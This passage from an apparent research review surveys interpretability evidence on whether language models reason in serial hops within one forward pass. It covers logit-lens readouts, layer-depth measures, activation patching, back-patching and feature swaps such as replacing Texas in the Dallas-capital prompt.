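Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Some of the best evidence from larger models comes from arithmetic, where random numbers make memorised answers unlikely. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is solved by computing 21, then 42, then 49. According to the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top rank first, at around 71% of the network's depth, followed by 42 about 8% of the depth later and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the calculation.

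However, the order depended on the criterion for counting a number as present. All three numbers began to rise in rank together, soon after the first third of the network, and separated only near the top. A researcher who counted a number as present once it entered the top thousand, for example, might have found no order.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found a similar order in DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used chains of equations with made-up variable names, such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?" The model has to reach 102, 81 and 243 before the answer, 164. In a logit-lens heatmap of 500 such problems, the intermediate values appeared in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, all at the position where the model was about to answer. The order was less clear when the model had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic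 numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. The sum was strongly readable, but the two numbers were faint and not clearly separated. Serial reasoning requires both numbers before the sum, but it doesn't predict an order between them because neither depends on the other.

For factual questions, Gurnee and colleagues have evidence about order that doesn't depend on reading names. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they replaced either the intermediate concept or the answer with an alternative at different depths and measured the effect on the output. When the replacements worked, replacing the concept took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. We would expect this if the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

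### How much order can establish

The order in which the intermediate and final answers appear can be informative when nothing else differs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on two-hop questions, the final answer became likely before a clear intermediate answer had formed while the model was memorising, but the intermediate answer came first once the model could generalise. In a model trained on ordinary text, though, the same order can mean different things for different questions.

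Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, checked what the order meant by editing the model. They gave Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and similar prompts about cities and countries elsewhere in the world. The model answered 25 of the U.S. questions and 30 of the world questions correctly. With the Jacobian lens at the last token, the state appeared before its capital in 92% of the U.S. questions, with a median layer of 23 for the state and 27 for the capital. In 77% of the world questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier. Judging by order alone, the model seemed to take two steps for American cities but to have memorised the capital for each foreign city.

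The edits contradicted this. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state or country with another one at the city's own token, the answer changed to the new capital in 92% of trials on U.S. questions and 98% on world questions. Random edits of the same kind never worked. The model could evidently go from country to capital for foreign cities too, despite the order at the last token. In the Dallas question, "Texas" did appear before the answer at the last token, but it was largely irrelevant there, since replacing the state at that token produced the new capital in at most 8% of the U.S. trials.

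These results come from one small model and a few dozen questions, but they give a rough idea of how often the order is misleading. An observation helps us choose between two explanations only if one makes it more likely than the other. Suppose the bridge came first in 90% of questions under hop-by-hop reasoning and 60% under parallel associations. Seeing the bridge first would turn even odds into 3 to 2 in favour of hop-by-hop reasoning, and seeing the answer first would turn them into 4 to 1 against. But if the bridge can come first in only 23% of questions under hop-by-hop reasoning, as the results on the world questions suggest, seeing the answer first at the last token is no longer evidence against hop-by-hop reasoning.

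The order in which intermediate and final answers appear is stronger evidence of serial reasoning when researchers read the position where the model uses the intermediate answer, and when the model has few other ways to reach the final answer. An equation with random numbers meets the second condition far better than a question about a famous singer. Researchers could use the lens to read Texas at "Dallas" from layer 6, but they needed an edit to show that the model used this copy.

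## Whether harder questions are settled in later layers

In Sternberg's memory experiments, people took longer to answer when they had more digits to remember. An equivalent test for a language model adds hops to a question and checks whether the answer settles in a later layer. If the model takes one hop at a time, it should finish a four-hop question in a later layer than a two-hop question. For this test, researchers need to find only the answer or the layers that affect it, not the bridge entity.

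The shift could be small, however. A model that used the doubling method would need only one more round for four links than for two. It could also start longer chains in an earlier layer and finish every chain in the same layer.

### No shift in large pretrained models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for a shift in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. They first measured which layers build on one another. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and compared what each later layer added to the residual stream:

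effect on a later layer = |normal addition − addition after the skip| / |normal addition|

On grade-school maths problems, skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. The late layers still mattered for the next token, but they seemed to refine the prediction mostly independently of one another. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. A chain of dependent steps would therefore have to fit mostly into the first half.

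Another experiment, residual erasure, tests up to which layer the model needs the information at a given token. It replaces the token's vector at one layer with an average vector from other text and checks whether the output changes. If a model worked through a sum from left to right, it should need the later numbers in higher layers than the earlier ones. In the sums that Csordás and colleagues examined, Llama needed all the numbers about equally until the middle of the network. But erasure only shows when a model stops reading from a number's position, and by then the model could have copied the number to another position and still be using it there.

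To compare many questions, the researchers reduced the skipping results to a depth score:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the average effect that skipping layer l has on the layers above it at later tokens. If a four-layer model has effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, its depth score is 2. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a harder question, the score would be 3. Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, and for each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The score didn't rise with the number of hops or the difficulty level. They conclude that models process everything with a fixed circuit and a fixed amount of computation, instead of solving parts of a problem and combining the solutions.

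The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, partly because each level had only 20 questions. If scores for individual questions had a standard deviation of four layers, the difference between two levels' average scores would have a standard error of 4 × √(2/20), or about 1.3 layers, so the study would usually fail to detect a real shift of two layers. The score also leaves out any step that a model both performs and uses at the same token. Since the researchers split each text at points within the answer, the score may largely miss the computation behind the answer's first token, where we would expect most of the hops.

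A constant depth is also compatible with serial reasoning. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiments, replacing the model's internal representation of a country changed the capital it output, so the model used an intermediate result. It could do that within the same layers for every question. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained how models solve harder problems without using more depth.

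Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to the Qwen 2.5 family and to three tests of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, grade-school maths, and problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition. They looked for the layer where a model switches from building up its prediction to refining it. One measure located the switch where the layers' outputs start to reinforce the residual stream instead of partly cancelling it. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, this gave layers 43, 46 and 46 for the three tests, slightly later for the two harder ones. A measure based on the logit lens gave layers 60, 57 and 59, slightly earlier for the harder ones.

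The logit-lens measure was not very stable. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model it gave layers 20, 1 and 24 for the same three tests, and Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge the problem. They also compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long chains of thought, and found no increase in depth. They attribute the better reasoning of these versions to writing more, rather than to doing more computation per token. This would also explain why competition problems don't appear to use more depth than easy ones, since a model that writes out its working can use more tokens on a harder problem without any one token being harder to produce.

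### Models trained for the task

Ordinary transformers can learn to use later layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, some with a standard design and others with a looped design called MoEUT. In the examples they inspected, all the models used more depth for later steps, the looped ones most clearly. The effect was stronger when the models weren't trained to predict the questions, whose text is mostly unpredictable. This change also raised accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, from 36% to 63% for the looped model and from 41% to 48% for the standard one.

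Further training of an existing model had a much smaller effect. After 10,000 steps of arithmetic training, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to compute more deeply by the average measures, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. General pretraining may establish patterns of computation that are hard to change later. However, Csordás and colleagues judged the models trained from scratch by inspecting four examples, so the difference needs a larger test.

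### Short and long family stories

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, using generated short stories about family relations. In one story, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text stops after "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word should be "daughter". The stories had 2 to 10 hops, with 100 stories at each length and no irrelevant facts. Each answer was one of 14 family words, all single tokens, so the model had to produce it in one forward pass.

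The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and read the final position with the logit lens. In every model, the 14 family words had a high combined probability by about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. In some larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

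Some of that gap could come from differences in final accuracy. Imagine that accuracy climbs steadily over eight layers, to 80% on short stories and 20% on long ones. It reaches 10% after one layer on the short stories and after four on the long ones, even though both curves start and stop rising at the same layers. The combined probability of the family words also rose earlier for short stories, but a model can predict that a family word comes next without working out which one. Longer stories also contain more text and more names, and either could delay the answer.

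Final accuracy can also mislead. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories in its middle layers, then fell to 10% at the output, where it often produced a fill-in-the-blank line instead of an answer. Curth and colleagues suspect the model was suited to a different prompt format. A measure based on when the correct answer settles permanently would record a late layer or none, even though the right word had appeared earlier.

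The researchers also traced how information moves through the network. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", which changed the correct answer. They then restored the original vector at one token and layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If it came back when they restored the vector at the changed word, the final position had not yet received the information by another route; if it came back when they restored the vector at the final position, the information had already arrived there.

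In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. In the main set of stories, it also tended to reach the final position earlier, though this did not hold in a second set with more varied relations. So pretrained models seem to use more layers to combine information in long stories, partly by starting at an earlier layer. This earlier start can't be detected from the layer of the final answer alone.

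Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories using either LoRA, which learned small adjustments to the attention components and left the rest of the model unchanged, or full fine-tuning, which changed every weight. Both kinds of model solved new stories of up to ten hops, and the tracing experiments showed that more layers combined information in longer stories. The fully fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, also settled the answers to longer stories in later layers, but the LoRA models settled answers at similar depths regardless of story length.

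The LoRA models also did better on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the fully fine-tuned models got worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its depth on ten hops has none left for longer chains. But the models that did best on the longest chains did not settle them in later layers. The hop count probably also overstates the difficulty of long stories. The family trees have only three generations, so long chains need many siblings, and adding a sibling usually leaves the final relation unchanged.

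### How averaging can hide a shift

Curth and colleagues think the earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report results that show how much averaging could matter. They used the tuned lens on facts from MQuAKE and recorded the first layer where each token of a correct answer became the top prediction. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token emerged at about layer 27 on average, the second at 20 and the third at 12. A later token can be easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as "City" is after "New York".

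The average of those three layers is 19.7. If an extra hop delayed only the first token, by three layers, the average would rise by one. Over a worked solution of a hundred tokens, the same delay would barely change the average. The length of the answer has a larger effect. Single-token answers emerged at about layer 15, while the first token of a longer answer emerged at about layer 25. Two questions with the same number of hops could therefore differ by ten layers because of how the model splits their answers into tokens.

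*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the variation between tokens to define a "deep-thinking ratio", the share of tokens in a response whose predictions keep changing until the deeper layers. Words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while answers and the numbers that follow an equals sign settle late. A model may therefore vary its depth a great deal within one response and still show the same average depth for easy and hard problems.

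Averaging doesn't fully explain the difference between the results. Curth and colleagues measured the layer at which an answer became readable at the final position, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured how much a layer affected later tokens, and one of these depths can change without the other. The two studies also used different models. Their results are compatible if pretrained models do most of their combining in a fairly fixed band of layers, and some finish slightly later on the longest chains.

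### A fixed layer for multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions seem to offer another way to compare difficulty with single-token answers. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tracked the letters A to D with the logit lens and found where each model committed to one. At each layer they ranked the four letters by score. They took the letter that the model finally chose for each question and averaged its rank over 100 questions. The hard decision layer is the one where this average improves most:

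hard decision layer = the l that maximises R(l−1) − R(l)

where R(l) is the average rank after layer l. The table gives the result for four tests, from everyday common sense to graduate-level science:

| Model | Layers | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 23 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 40 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 33 |
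| Mistral 7B | 32 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Qwen's output accuracy was 86% on CommonsenseQA and 41% on SuperGPQA, but its decision layer was the same on both. The layer also stayed the same with three, four or five options, and after LoRA training on each test. On CommonsenseQA, the logit lens's accuracy jumped from 26%, near chance, to 87% in that single layer.

Reporting one layer per test doesn't show whether the harder questions in that test settled later. In Qwen, few questions could have settled after layer 25, because the final choice had an average rank of 1.09 or better on every test by the end of that layer. In Llama, the average rank was still between 1.42 and 1.97, so the model had yet to settle on its final choice for many questions. Llama's decision layer is the point of fastest average change, and individual questions may have settled well after it.

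The fixed layer probably marks the point where a model turns its choice into a letter. If "Lula" is option B, a model could work out "Lula" in layer 15 and not convert it to "B" until layer 25. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that middle layers may encode an option in some other form that they didn't track. The choice of labels alone affected how gradually the answer emerged. With roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy was only 57% at layer 25 and rose to 77% by the output, while with ordinary numerals it had already reached 73% at layer 25.

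An experiment by Gupta and colleagues also suggests that models choose labels in a separate stage. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it into a question with options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a later one. The model had evidently gathered the possible labels by the middle of the network. If every multiple-choice question ends with the same labelling stage, the letter can appear at the same layer whether the reasoning before it took one hop or four.

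### Links to human response times

If a model's successive layers correspond to successive moments of human thought, questions that the model settles in later layers should take people longer to answer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested this in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* with 18 language models and two vision models. Many of their questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, Chicago is a tempting answer for the capital of Illinois because it is larger than Springfield, and a whale is easy to mistake for a fish rather than a mammal because it looks like one.

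At each layer, the researchers took the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which this difference stays at or above zero. Their "change of mind" measures how far the model first leaned the wrong way and then recovered:

change of mind = min(0, final difference) − lowest difference

The change of mind is zero if the model never preferred the wrong answer. For example, if the difference runs −1, −3, −1, +2 over four layers, the time to decision is 4 and the change of mind is 3. If the last value were −1, the change of mind would be 2, because the difference would rise only from −3 to −1 and not reach zero.

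Tempting answers generally delayed the decision. They also produced larger reversals in preference on capitals and animals, but not on the two question sets that required more reasoning. On the capitals that people had to recall, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B tended to prefer the larger city in its middle layers and the capital by the end. GPT-2 preferred the larger city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B preferred the capital throughout. Some of the delay reflects mistakes, because the researchers recorded the last layer as the decision time whenever a model never chose the right answer.

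Measures across layers also helped predict how people behaved, including their accuracy, response times and how often they pressed backspace. These measures often improved on predictions based only on the model's final output. However, many individual correlations were close to zero, and larger models were not consistently better predictors. The capitals are especially relevant to hidden reasoning because recalling Springfield takes one hop, just as recalling Paris does. An answer can settle later without an extra hop because a competing answer was more probable in earlier layers.

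Riccio and Maturo studied reading, where the links to human timing are much weaker. They used resolution depth, the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, to help predict reading times for 81,957 words in eight collections of text. Across ten models, words resolved in later layers took people slightly longer to read, as did the words after them. For GPT-2 models on one collection of news articles, a one-standard-deviation increase in resolution depth went with readers taking 0.6% to 1.3% longer to move past the word, or roughly 2 to 4 milliseconds on a 300-millisecond reading.

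Over all the words and models, resolution depth improved the predictions by 0.26 millinats per word (p = 0.001). A millinat is a thousandth of a unit of log-likelihood, so the probability assigned to the observed reading times rose by about 0.026% per word. This was about 2% of the improvement from including how surprising the words were at the output. This average counts every word equally, and two collections supplied 72% of the words. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight collections as a sample and estimated the average for such collections, the gain was 0.07 millinats per word and not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

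Resolution depth predicted reading times better than the same measure with the layers shuffled in seven of the eight collections, by an average of 0.23 millinats (p = 0.016), so it did contain some information about the order of the layers. But the saturation layer, which is closer to what most people mean by the layer where an answer settles, gave no improvement. To explain the resolution-depth effect, Riccio and Maturo suggest that later resolution might mean a word takes more computation, or that the middle layers might simply help estimate how likely the word seems to a human reader. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many steps either the people or the models took to predict each word.

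### Late answers without extra steps

Harder questions tend to have less certain answers, rarer answers and more plausible alternatives. Each of these can delay an answer even if the number of hops stays the same. For example, a model might retrieve a name in layer 10, with each later layer doubling the name's odds against the leading candidate. A name that starts at odds of 1 to 4 draws level in layer 12. A rarer name that starts at 1 to 64 draws level in layer 16. If the context favours the leading candidate, so that the first name's odds grow only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the first name needs four layers to draw level instead of two. And if the model ends up only 40% sure of the name, a readout with a 50% threshold will never record it.

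The effect of rarity appears in real models. Gupta and colleagues found that in the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, although those tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. A common word can therefore settle early because it was the default guess. Articles such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When Gupta and colleagues trained a version of the lens with far less influence from the most frequent token, it still ranked that token first in early layers, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from the lens alone.

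Rarer words don't always resolve later. When Riccio and Maturo compared words that were equally surprising at the output, the late-resolving ones were usually shorter and more common. Many, such as "and", "in" and "to", start a new phrase, where the nearby words leave several continuations open. Their measure of when a word resolves also differs from the first layer at which it ranks top. When they didn't match words for surprisal, those with less certain predictions tended to resolve later in 79 of 80 combinations of model and collection, though the correlations were modest. Anyone who compares easy and hard questions without matching their final probabilities will probably find some of this difference too.

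A better comparison would change the number of hops and keep the answer the same. "Stevie Wonder's mother is" and "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" should both end in "Lula", but the second takes one more hop. Researchers could keep only pairs where the model gives the answer about the same final probability in both prompts, and add neutral words to make the prompts equally long. They could then repeat the test with familiar and obscure names, as Sternberg combined blurred digits with longer lists. If an extra hop delayed both kinds of name by about three layers, rarity would be a poor explanation for the delay. Curth and colleagues come closest to this design because they draw all their answers from the same 14 words, but their longer stories contain more text and the models are less accurate on them.

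## Experiments that alter the intermediate answer

Researchers also alter the intermediate answer inside the network, because reading it out can't show whether the model uses it. If a model names the mother of a song's singer by first identifying the singer, then swapping in a different singer should change which mother it names.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces a hidden vector in one run with a vector from another run. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and the same prompt with "Thriller". Michael Jackson sang "Thriller", and his mother is Katherine.

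1. Run the model on the "Thriller" prompt, the donor, and save its vectors.
2. Run it on the "Superstition" prompt, the base, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Run the base prompt again, but at one layer and position insert the vector saved from the donor.
4. Let the later layers finish, and compare the output with that of the normal base run.

For any answer,

effect = probability after the replacement − probability in the normal run

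If the replacement lowers "Lula" from 60% to 10% and raises "Katherine" from 1% to 45%, the effects are −50 and +44 percentage points. Liu and colleagues used the same difference with the sign reversed in their noise experiment. Adding noise can show that the model needs something in a vector, and using a donor prompt also lets researchers predict which new answer should appear.

The choice of donor determines what the experiment tests, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out. In that study of multiple-choice questions, some donor prompts changed the letter of the correct option and others changed its content. In the song example, a donor with a different title tests for information about the song, and a donor with "father" in place of "mother" tests for information about the relation. Researchers can also do the reverse and restore original vectors in an altered prompt,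 as Curth and colleagues did with family stories. According to *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), if the right answer returns, the vector carries information the model needs for the task.

Like residual erasure, repeating the replacement at each layer shows up to which layer the model depends on a position. Once attention has copied the necessary information from the title to "is", changing the vector at the title no longer affects the answer.

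A simple swap of the whole vector doesn't distinguish serial reasoning from direct recall, however. The vector at "Thriller" encodes the song as well as the singer, so a model that had memorised a link from each song to the singer's mother would also switch to "Katherine". The researcher has to change the singer and leave the song alone. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, make this kind of partial replacement with the formula

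h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

where P keeps only the directions in which a probe finds the intermediate answer. For the song, the two explanations then make different predictions:

| Replacement at the song's title | Serial reasoning | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector from "Thriller", in a low layer | Katherine | Katherine |
| Singer only, once the model has identified the singer | Katherine | Lula |
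| Singer only, after the information has moved to "is" | Lula | Lula |
| Singer only, from another Stevie Wonder song | Lula | Lula |

Only replacing the singer at the right time distinguishes between the explanations. The last row is a control. If the answer changed there, that would suggest the replacement had damaged the computation.

### Making the singer easier to recall

An early test strengthened the intermediate answer instead of replacing it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues gave Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". To measure recall of the singer, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log-probability of the first token of the singer's name.

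For the first hop, they compared this recall score with the score on a prompt that doesn't refer to Stevie Wonder. To make that prompt, they changed either the song to "Thriller" or the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model ignored the description, the original prompt would score higher half the time.

For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with its predictions after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

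consistency = −½ × [H(two-hop, one-hop) + H(one-hop, two-hop)]

H is the cross-entropy, which tends to be large when two sets of probabilities disagree. This measure works even if the model has the wrong name for the mother, because it needs no correct answer. The researchers then moved the hidden vector h slightly in the direction that raised recall fastest:

h′ = h + α × (gradient of recall)

They checked whether consistency began to rise as α increased from zero. By the chain rule, it does so when the gradients of recall and consistency point in broadly the same direction. In an untrained model, this happened about half the time. In the best layer of each trained model, the success rates were:

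| | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, with a different song for comparison | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, with a different relation for comparison | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at the first hop but not the second. In the 7B model, both hops succeeded on up to 46% of prompts when the comparison used a different song, compared with 25% by chance. But hops with individual success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed 45% of the time if they were independent, so success on one hop seems to have had little to do with success on the other.

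The averages combine question types with very different results. For questions about the founder of a person's university or the president of a country identified by its anthem, the second hop succeeded on more than 80% of prompts at every model size. Up to 12 of the 52 types gave what Yang and colleagues considered strong evidence for the full chain. They say the serial pathway occurs in more than 80% of such cases, but their threshold for both hops together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

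The second-hop test records only whether consistency improves, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Consistency can also improve without making "Lula" more likely. The test could also miss real second hops, because the direction that makes "Stevie" easier to read with the logit lens may not be the one that later layers use. Yang and colleagues regard their results as a possible lower bound, partly for this reason and partly because they tracked one pathway through one layer at a time.

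### Back-patching and the second hop

Biran and colleagues asked why a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. In six models, they compared two-hop questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own. After they screened out shortcuts, each group had 172 to 656 questions.

They applied Patchscopes at the end of the subject, such as "Imagine", and at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of questions where Patchscopes found each name, with the average layer of its first appearance in brackets:

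| Model | Bridge at subject, correct cases | Bridge at subject, incorrect cases | Right answer at last token, correct cases | Right answer at last token, incorrect cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) | 47% (17.5) |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) | 40% (17.2) |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) | 50% (35.9) |
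| Pythia 6.9B | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) | 52% (17.2) |

In every row, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average. It appeared almost as often when the model failed as when it succeeded, so many failures must have occurred after the first hop. Patchscopes even found the right answer at the last token in a third to two-thirds of the failures. Either the model had reached the answer and then output something else, or Patchscopes had completed the second hop itself.

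Biran and colleagues suspected that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, after the layers that store facts about John Lennon have run. In four of the models, the bridge appeared later in the incorrect cases, by as much as three layers in Llama 3 8B, but it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

To test whether information passes from the subject to the last token, they blocked attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token, both by using Patchscopes and by examining what each layer added there. At least one of these tests was positive in 78% to 97% of the correct cases, mostly in the middle layers. This shows that information flows between the positions but not what that information is, since blocking attention to "Imagine" would also break a direct link from the song to Yoko Ono.

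Their main experiment, back-patching, takes a vector from a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer of a second run on the same prompt. In a 32-layer model, for example, the output of layer 20 might replace the output of layer 10. The model then runs layers 11 to 32 on a vector that has already been through 20 layers. If "John Lennon" had appeared too late for the lower layers to use, they could now use it.

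With the best choice of layers for each question, back-patching at the subject corrected from 32% of failures (in Llama 2 13B) to 66% (in Pythia 6.9B). Back-patching at the last token corrected from 36% to 62%, and worked better than back-patching at the subject in all four Llama models. At the last token of Llama 2 13B, it worked best when the vector moved from an upper layer to a lower one, as we would expect if the lower layers held facts that the upper ones lacked.

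These rates depend on knowing the answer in advance, because Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as repaired if any pair produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by chance, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. Attempts on the same question are far from independent, so chance successes should inflate the rates by less than this. One could estimate the inflation by counting how often the same search produces a plausible wrong answer, such as another musician's wife. On questions that the model already answered correctly, some pair always preserved the answer, but this test is easy to pass because neighbouring layers have similar vectors.

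Back-patching gives the model extra depth. In the example, the computation passes through 42 layers instead of 32. Biran and colleagues describe the method similarly and attribute its success to the extra layers. A successful repair therefore shows what the model could do with more layers, not what it did in the original run. Some repairs may also help the model finish the first hop rather than perform the second. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the subject worked best with vectors from low layers, where the first hop takes place.

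A model can also fail because of the form in which it stores the intermediate answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B stores authors in a form suited to saying their names, but not to looking up further facts about them. At the end of a phrase such as "*Emma* was written by", the logit lens ranked the author in the top ten for 78% of 1,302 known facts. At the corresponding point in "The person who wrote *Emma* died in", it did so for at most 0.1% in any layer from 8 to 26.

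Replacing the layer 8 vector there with the one the model produces when it reads the author's name raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39% on 758 questions. The model then had the author early and in a usable form but still failed on 61% of the questions, so getting the author too late or in an unsuitable form can explain only some failures. A linear conversion between the two forms, fitted on half the authors, didn't help with the other half.

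### Replacing Texas with another state

The best-known swap comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They first trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, in place of the MLP neurons. They then traced how the features active on this prompt influenced one another, and grouped related features under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

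In the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. In parallel, features for "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" features together raised the score of Austin. So the step from Dallas to Texas was serial, while the step from Texas to Austin combined two contributions, much as the model in Chughtai and colleagues' study combined associations to reach "Italy". The graph also had a connection from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypassed Texas.

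The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features shut down the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely intact, and the model's two leading answers became Albany and Sacramento. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely intact. The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

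They then suppressed Texas and added features for another place, taken from a prompt about a city there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the resulting probabilities:

| City in the other prompt | Added features | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
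| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these answers. The later layers must have used the state. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude performed genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt alongside shortcut reasoning.

This result comes from a single question, which the researchers present as a case where their method worked. They estimate that attribution graphs give a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Later work has made the result look less exceptional. A collaboration between several laboratories, reported by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, found both the Texas step and direct paths from Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. Swaps also changed the models' answers when Zahedi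 and colleagues tried them in Gemma 3 4B and Anthropic tried them in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When an edit creates an unnatural state

The larger doses in the Dallas experiment call for caution. Setting the China features to eight times their usual strength and the Texas features to negative values may produce a vector that never occurs when the model reads ordinary text. The model's response might then show what the later layers can do with such a vector, rather than what they did with "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that concepts other than American states fit less naturally into the mechanism. The California and Georgia swaps are better evidence because they needed smaller doses.

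In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested another result from the same Anthropic paper and found that such edits can be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues had reported that Claude chooses a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the next line, and that adding features for a different rhyme at that token changed the line, while adding them elsewhere did not. Jacopin tried similar edits on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He reproduced the pattern but found no sign that these models stored a planned rhyme at the line break.

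He then replaced the whole vector at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If the natural vector had contained the plan, many more lines should have changed. The result shows that adding features at a position can steer a model even if it doesn't normally store the relevant information there. It doesn't refute the claim about Claude, because the models tested were small.

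Natural donors and careful controls address much of this objection. Massoli and colleagues tested a small looped model, which runs the same four layers six times, on ten-hop chains of made-up facts. Each donor had a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. They replaced only the component encoding the current intermediate entity at one token. The final answer changed to the one implied by the donor in 79% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the loop.

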